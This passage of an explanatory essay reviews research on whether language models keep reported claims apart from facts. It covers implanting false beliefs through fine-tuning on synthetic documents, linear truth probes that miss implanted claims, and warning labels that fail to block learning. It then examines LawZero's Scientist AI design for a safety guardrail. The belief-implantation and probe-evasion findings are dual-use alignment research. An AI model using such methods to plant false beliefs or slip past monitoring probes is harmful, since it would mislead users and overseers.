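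To find out how the models represented the claims, the researchers trained a standard truth probe on general knowledge. For all but the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the implanted statement as true and the correct one as false. Persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) had much the same effect on the probe, even though models prompted this way often abandoned the claims under pressure. A standard probe can therefore classify a statement as true even when the model won't maintain it, which agrees with the earlier evidence that such probes respond to context.

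Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and trained probes to separate true from false on these claims and on 20 subjects with no implanted claims. They tested each probe on a subject it had not seen in training.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
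| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

For the most plausible claims, the researchers found no linear difference between a false report the model had learned and a fact. The detectable claims are harder to interpret. A probe might succeed because the model still represents them as false, or because the synthetic documents, which contained unusually many words expressing surprise, left some other trace. *Fresh in memory* (2025) shows that a model's activations also encode when it learned something, which could reveal any recent addition. The 20 implanted true claims were a control for this, since a probe that only detected recent training would have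 classified them as false too.

Plausibility also predicted how firmly the model adopted a claim. Before training, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. That probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A false claim about gravity conflicts with everything else the model has learned about physics, while the model has learned little that would conflict with a false claim about a recent sporting event.

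Weighing reports could explain this too, but only if the model does not count each document as fresh evidence. If each of the 40,000 documents multiplied the odds of a claim by just 1.01, the combined factor would be about 10¹⁷³, enough to overwhelm any prior doubt. Training does not actually multiply odds, and its result depends on how easily the weights can accommodate a claim. But the model learned the inverse cube law poorly, which suggests that the number of reports matters less than how well they fit the rest of what the model has stored. The model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It seems to have kept both the false law and the true one, and used one or the other depending on the task.

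### Documents labelled false

A person who saw "this document is false" above a baking guide would not use its oven temperature. Slocum and colleagues put such warnings on every training document. In one version, they wrote that somebody had inserted the document into the training data "to make them believe something false". In a longer version, they also summarised the false claims and explained exactly what was wrong with them. Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others.

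The model understood the warnings well enough to recognise the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. But it did not apply this to what it learned, so it stored the claims without the information that they were false. In one variation the warning said the document came from an imaginary country, and in others the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, but the warnings still protected it only from the absurd claims.

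An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claims false and told the model to act as though they were true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction at the top of an ordinary document was less effective, although it kept the model from treating the most absurd claims as true.

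Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the model adopt a role, and that training then changed the role instead of the model's usual way of answering. This fits the evidence that a short prompt can change a model's answers without erasing the facts from its activations. If so, a model keeps a false claim separate when it can attribute the claim to a separate speaker, and a warning at the top of a document apparently does not provide one.

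The labelled documents and the tag experiment, where a random string was enough to make a model learn less from a source, may have given different results because of what else each model saw in training. Krasheninnikov's model had seen thousands of questions whose answers contradicted the bad source. Slocum's model saw the warning only beside the claims themselves, with no further text that rewarded it for using the correct temperature. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting "450°F" where the document prints it, with or without a warning. A model may need to see that a label helps it predict text before the label affects what it learns, even if it already understands the words.

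Sutradhar and Roger (2026) deliberately gave a label such a record in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, and put each document's claim in a special tag before it. They also included documents about true claims, so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They then put false claims about new subjects in the tag and asked the model about them. The original model treated the claim as its own knowledge in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

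They also looked for signs that the model internally marked these claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network pushes the model towards. When a false claim appeared in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the original model's activations. In the model trained to rely on the tag, they were no more prominent than for a true claim. The same was true of a model fine-tuned on documents about one false claim when it was shown that claim, but such words were still prominent for other false claims.

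The original model's response is fairly good evidence that it compares a statement in the prompt with stored information, and the response after training shows that false text can change the result of that comparison. But the trained model backed away from the claim more easily under pressure than models trained on a single claim, so the absence of words like "wrong" did not mean that it held the claim as firmly as ordinary knowledge.

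Training on one false claim can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, and measured the difference between the average probability of "real" for the real ones and for the fictional ones. This difference shrank in models fine-tuned on documents about one false claim. The model trained on thousands of claims with the tag kept most of the original difference, perhaps because it had learned to connect the false claims with the tag.

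### "X" and "my brother believes X"

Many texts explicitly report a belief. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true, and it gives a reader information about the brother but almost none about France. A model that separates events from reports should treat the sentence as true and still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and showed the resulting sentences to models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. After each sentence, they asked the model two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They counted the model as following the sentence only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They included only facts that the model had got right without the sentence.

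Reports of somebody else's belief persuaded models significantly less than most other phrasings, as did weak claims such as "The capital of France might be London." Commands to remember the claim and appeals to an authority persuaded them more. The models therefore distinguished between asserting a claim and attributing it to someone. These results only rank the phrasings, so reported beliefs may still have had some effect. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models generally followed the false sentences less often.

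Following a false sentence isn't always a mistake. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive phrasings, and a user who writes this probably wants an answer that accepts the premise. In most comparisons, base models followed the false sentences at least as often as assistants did. That is reasonable for a text predictor, because a document that begins by saying London is the capital of France may well continue that way.

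Stories in which a character is mistaken test this more directly, because the model has to track both an event and a belief about it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 short passages in which, for example, John puts a book in a box and somebody else moves it to a basket. In half of them, John sees the move. The passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", and the model's probabilities for "box" and "basket" show which location it predicts.

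Of 41 models, 14 gave significantly different probabilities depending on whether John had seen the move. The best model chose the right one of two locations 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across models was 56.4%, barely above chance. Larger models generally did better, but most of the models tested were small. The best performers included a base model, so text prediction can produce some of this ability without training as an assistant.

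Both people and models were also more likely to expect a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks for". Writers have little reason to say that someone thinks the book is in the box if it plainly is, so "thinks" often signals that the belief may be wrong. Here, reporting bias helps the reader judge how the belief relates to the fact. Trott and colleagues found that the verb affected people no more than it affected some models, so the statistics of language could account for its effect on people. What John had seen affected people more than it affected any model.

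### A store of events or a tally of reports

Much of this evidence can be explained without assuming that models keep a separate store of events. A model could learn to favour the reliable tag from which source agrees with other texts, and it could fail to adopt an implausible claim because too many other documents contradict it. Krestnikov's results can also be explained without such a store, since small models trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions preferred the correct ones mainly when the errors followed no consistent rule.

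The way claims spread to other tasks is better evidence for some kind of separate store. A model that has read about cake temperatures and then sets the temperature in a program for an oven is using the content of the documents, not just their wording. The matching losses in the tag experiment also support a separate store, because the model could predict both sources' definitions equally well but relied more on one of them. A model that expects John to look in the box after the book has moved to the basket must represent something about John's belief separately from the book's location.

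But a store that separates claims from their wording can still contain false claims. Both accounts have trouble explaining the result with the labelled documents. A model that tracked events should have rejected a claim it could recognise as false, and a model that assessed reports carefully should have given the documents little weight. Instead, the model put the cake claim in the same store as ordinary facts about baking, despite the warning.

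## Marking reports as reports in the training data

The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put on false documents did little to stop a model from learning the claims, perhaps because training still rewarded the model for predicting the false text under each warning. Bengio and colleagues want to change both the data and the task. Their design is the Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x and outputs Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x, instead of continuing text. Before training, software rewrites the whole corpus to mark each record as either an observation or something somebody said.

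Their main motive is safety. A model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate the goals and deceptions in it. They hope a model that treats such text as evidence about the people who wrote it will not imitate them.

### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues call the rewriting *epistemic contextualization*. Every record in the new corpus is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. Statements from ordinary sources count as communication acts by default. "City beat Rovers 2–1" would become something like "The Courier stated on 4 May that City beat Rovers 2–1".

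Bengio and colleagues' main example comes from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ includes the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data would record that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate variable. They expect the Predictor to give the claim a negligible probability because it fits badly with the rest of the data.

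The same method works for text that makes no claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is one or the other. Every record can therefore be true, which matters because the Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data, and D_n is the set of n records. Conditioning on a record means treating it as certain. If the record were "the Earth accelerates upward", this would rule out every world in which the Earth does not. Conditioning on the society's having said so rules out only the worlds in which it never did.

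The framework also uses separate variables to represent which statement somebody collected as each record. In principle, this lets the Predictor correct for reporting bias, because a writer's mention of a black sheep is then evidence about writers as well as about sheep.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewriting adds information without removing any. One could recover an ordinary text predictor by asking for the probability that the Courier's sentence continues with a particular token. A good enough Predictor would then predict reports as well as a language model does, and could also answer questions about the match. They have not tested this.

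### How a report gives a signal about an event

Training with labels alone could produce a model that learns only who says what. The design therefore includes a second model, the Explainer, which proposes latent statements that might explain a record. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are. Whenever a source asserts x, the Explainer must include x among its proposals. If the Courier reports that City won, for example, the Explainer may propose that the reporter supports City, but it must also propose that City won.

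Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for training rather than a finished algorithm, but a simple case shows where the signal would come from. Let p be the Predictor's probability that City won, a the probability that the Courier reports a win if they did, and b the probability that it reports a win if they did not. Then

P(report) = p · a + (1 − p) · b

If training raises the logarithm of this probability, the pressure on p is its derivative,

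(a − b) / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

With p = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the derivative is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The report raises the probability that City won, although no record gives the result as an observation. For the Flat Earth Society, a and b are both close to 1, because the society would make its claim whether or not it was true. The derivative is then close to zero, so the society's list gives the claim almost no support. An ordinary text predictor has no p to adjust unless it happens to form one.

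However, swapping a with b and p with 1 − p doesn't change the probability of the report, so something other than the Courier's reports has to determine which value of the variable means a win.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They say that an ordinary model would learn to repeat it, whereas contextualized copies would teach the model about the people who say it "without necessarily affecting" whether the model agrees. The word "necessarily" is needed because each independent page would add a little evidence for a flat Earth, while copies of one page should count only once. The protection therefore depends on whether the model can work out who copied whom, which a record's source, venue and date may not reveal.

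### Why facts should dominate the explanations

Including "City won" among the possible explanations does not guarantee that it will explain anything. Bengio and colleagues assume (Assumption 4.10) that, with enough data, the most probable causal models of the corpus will typically give a central role to factual variables, meaning properties of the world other than communication acts. They give three reasons.

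Facts cause reports, because people's beliefs generally come from the state of the world and what they say depends on what they believe. A causal model that includes the match should therefore give the newspapers' reports of it a higher probability than a model that treats the reports as having no further cause. Even when one report influences another, it does so through something in the world, such as the second writer's state of mind.

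Second, one fact can explain many reports. A property of a compound explains what chemists write about it in many contexts, whereas a model that doesn't represent the property has to account for each context separately. This is the common-cause argument again, and it has the same weakness, since a single agency dispatch can also explain many reports.

Third, facts constrain one another in a way that reports do not. If City beat Rovers, then Rovers lost and City gained points in the league table. But it can be true both that the Courier reported a City win and that the Herald reported a Rovers win. Constraints between facts help test the Flat Earth claim. On a flat Earth accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², a dropped ball would fall much as we observe, but if that Earth accelerated as one piece, measured gravity would be the same everywhere. It is actually about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83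 m/s² at the poles.

The first reason supports less than it seems to. Because "factual" covers everything except communication acts, it includes a reporter's beliefs and an editor's taste in headlines. A causal model could satisfy Assumption 4.10 by explaining what every newspaper prints by its staff's beliefs, with almost no role for the match itself. Such a model would be correct for Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia.

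Bengio and colleagues could reply that the beliefs also need explaining, and that the match explains why reporters who watched it agree. This reply is good for a cup final but weaker for a folk remedy that people learn from their grandparents, because the history of the belief may explain everything they say whether or not the remedy works.

Contextualization also cannot settle a question that the records leave open. If a corpus contains only the results that newspapers printed, for example, a predictor cannot determine whether the newspapers agree because of the match or because of an agency's dispatch. The proposal does change the right answer in such a case, which becomes to divide the probability between the two accounts in proportion to their prior probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system "rests in that ambiguity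 and averages across both possibilities".

### What "City won" would mean to the Predictor

A variable can help explain the data and still not mean what its name suggests. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will interpret statements adequately. It should not confidently exclude a statement's intended meaning unless the data logically rule it out, and it should express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty.

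For example, suppose that the Predictor is evenly split between two readings of "this remedy cures colds". On one, the statement is about colds and has a probability of 0.1. On the other, it is about what people generally say and has a probability of 0.95. The answer should then be

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525

This is more cautious than 0.95, but a user who saw only the number could not tell whether the doubt was about the remedy or about what the sentence means.

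Bengio and colleagues support the assumption partly by pointing to the linguistic skill of existing language models, which they think a good Predictor would match. They accept that this skill does not guarantee that a variable refers to the right thing, so they add an argument they call semantic anchoring. The words "City won" name the event and also appear in reports of it, so a model can save space by using one representation for both. That representation also has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and logical consequences. A variable with a deviant meaning would need a longer description and would have to make up for this by explaining the data better.

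A particular worry is that "City won" could come to mean "sources widely say that City won". Taken literally, that meaning is logically inconsistent. Suppose the Courier reports that City won and their striker scored, the Herald that City won but he didn't score, and the Post that City lost although he scored. Two of the three papers report that City won, and two report that the striker scored, but only one reports both. If "true" meant "most papers say so", each statement would be true but their combination would be false, which can't happen with a variable that respects logical consequences.

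A subtler version is harder to exclude. "City won" might mean that the account respected sources have settled on includes a win. Such an account can be consistent, survive translation, and imply many things that nobody has written down. It also may not need a longer description than the truth. When most sources share an error, this reading explains their statements directly, while the correct reading must also explain how they went wrong.

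The correct reading has an advantage when the corpus contains evidence that does not depend on the sources' agreement. Measurements from a clinical trial could show that a popular remedy does nothing. A writer might also mention a consequence of the truth without noticing that it conflicts with the accepted account. But a corpus built this way would contain few direct observations of much of history or of most football matches.

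Bengio and colleagues consider a related objection, that the Predictor may handle factual statements badly in areas where it has observed few of them. They answer that the Explainer's rule makes the Predictor assign probabilities to factual statements in every area where people make claims. This would give the Predictor practice in all those areas, but practice does not determine what the statements mean. The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe could also get a lot of practice answering questions about the truth.

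The Predictor's network might also contain information that never appears in its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could have internal representations that the Explainer cannot put into words, and they describe the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partly solved.

### Who decides what is an observation

A measurement reaches a corpus much as a match report does. LawZero's explainer for general readers, *The Case for Scientist AI*, gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a factual statement. That figure comes from thermometers, station logs and somebody's calculation, and would probably reach a corpus through a website. If the corpus presents the figure as an observation, the Predictor cannot allow for an error at any of these steps.

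The jammed wind gauge in Friedl and colleagues' example shows what this could cost. Suppose that wind and no wind are equally likely, that the gauge is right 99% of the time, and that it shows no wind. Two other instruments at the station, each right 95% of the time, show wind, and all three make their errors independently. If the corpus records the gauge's reading as a report, the odds of no wind are

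99 / (19 × 19) ≈ 0.27

which is a probability of about 22%. If the corpus records "no wind" as an observation, the target probability is 1, and reports from other instruments cannot lower it.

Bengio and colleagues assume that only true things are observed, and rely on contextualization to ensure this. They expect rare errors and suggest checking data quality, and abstaining more often where safety is at stake. Designers could instead record that the gauge displayed "no wind", which stays true when the gauge jams. But unless they also trusted the gauge enough to record the wind directly, the corpus would contain fewer direct facts about the wind, and the meaning of "there was no wind" would depend more heavily on Assumption 4.11.

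It is also unclear how the rule applies to scientific theories. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, though it is not a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. Yet Bengio and colleagues say communicated theories should count as communication acts, so that the system does not have to accept the current consensus. LawZero may have meant the smoking example only to show the form of a factual statement, since the Predictor uses the same form for hypotheses.

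Bengio and colleagues allow designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, which causes no trouble when the designers are right. Fornasiere and colleagues use Ptolemy to illustrate the value of attribution, because it is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth but true that he wrote that it does. However, a team building such a corpus in Ptolemy's day might well have marked his claim as a verified fact, and the Predictor could then never have learned otherwise from later reports.

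Communication acts also have recorders. The record "The Courier stated that City won" treats the Courier's statement as directly observed, but the crawler found only a page with the Courier's name on it. Somebody could have faked the page, as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out about web addresses. A more cautious record would describe the page and treat "the Courier stated this" as a latent variable.

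Quotations require more variables. "The Herald reports that the manager said the referee admitted a mistake" needs separate variables for whether the manager said this, whether the referee admitted a mistake, and whether there was a mistake. The software would have to separate such claims across an entire corpus, and also recognise a fan's "brilliant defending" as sarcasm. At that scale, a language model would probably do this work, and its misreadings would become part of the recorder. Bengio and colleagues leave attacks on this software to future work.

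### Moral and contested claims

Some contested claims pose no special difficulty. One of LawZero's examples is whether global average temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. That question has a definite answer that nobody knows yet, so the Predictor can treat it as a latent variable like any other.

Moral claims are harder, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization doesn't have to take a side, because it only has to record who said what. Everyone can agree that the sentence "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false, whatever they think about the claim inside it. Bengio and colleagues add that their argument for accuracy covers only claims with definite truth values, and that they cannot guarantee the system would arrive at moral truth.

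This works for the records but not for the Explainer's rule. If the software treats "torture is wrong" as a claim, the Explainer has to include a variable for whether torture is wrong, and every such variable is either true or false. If the software treats the sentence as an expression of preference, like "Red is the best color", no such variable is needed. The first choice conflicts with the view that moral sentences only express attitudes, and the second conflicts with the view that they state facts. "City deserved to win" raises the same question, and a football corpus would contain thousands of sentences like it.

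In practice, users could ask a more definite question. LawZero says the Predictor could estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle, though somebody would still have to choose the principle. Designers who use the Predictor as a guardrail, a check that blocks outputs likely to cause harm, face a similar choice about which outcomes count as harmful. Bengio and colleagues say that people should make that choice.

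### Tests and results so far

Bengio and colleagues describe both assumptions as premises to test, not as consequences of their mathematics. They name several tests, and the right-hand column of this table shows them applied to football.

| Assumption | Proposed test | Football example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts dominate explanations (4.10) | Inspect the Explainer's proposals | Three reports of a win should lead back to the win, not just to the papers' habits |
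| Facts dominate explanations (4.10) | Check answers about facts and claims for consistency across contexts | The probability that City won should not depend on which paper the question mentions, if the evidence is the same |
| Statements have their intended meaning (4.11) | Compare a fact with a report of it | After a known misprint, "City won" and "the Courier stated that City won" should get different probabilities |
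| Statements have their intended meaning (4.11) | Paraphrase and translate | "City beat Rovers" and "Rovers lost to City" should get the same probability |
| Statements have their intended meaning (4.11) | Check contradictions and logical consequences | "City won 2–1" should never be more probable than "City won" |
| Statements have their intended meaning (4.11) | Use areas where the data consist mostly of claims | The Predictor should still separate fact from report for matches known only from newspapers |

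These tests could expose a Predictor that had learned only who says what, but most of them would miss one that had learned the account respected sources agree on. Such a Predictor could give consistent answers across different wordings and recognise the Courier's misprint because the other papers contradicted it.

A more demanding test would use a corpus in which most sources share an error and a few independent records reveal it. Researchers could invent a league, keep the true results, and write newspaper reports that all copy an unreliable news agency. They could then add direct observations of some matches and ask the Predictor about the others. A Predictor that treated "City won" as a statement about the match should lower its confidence in the papers' results across the league.

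Such a test could start with an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to learn only from contextualized data, so they do not intend to build it from such a model. But they suggest that fine-tuning a language model with their objective and data could provide evidence about whether the approach makes models safer and more accurate.

By late November 2026, LawZero had not published an implementation of the Scientist AI or results from training on contextualized data. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July press release for the paper, presents it as a mathematical framework. LawZero's *Research* page includes experiments on whether existing language models can detect changes to their own activations, but none on contextualization. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales.

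In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing power for training and evaluating the project's main components. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether other AI systems' actions would cause harm.
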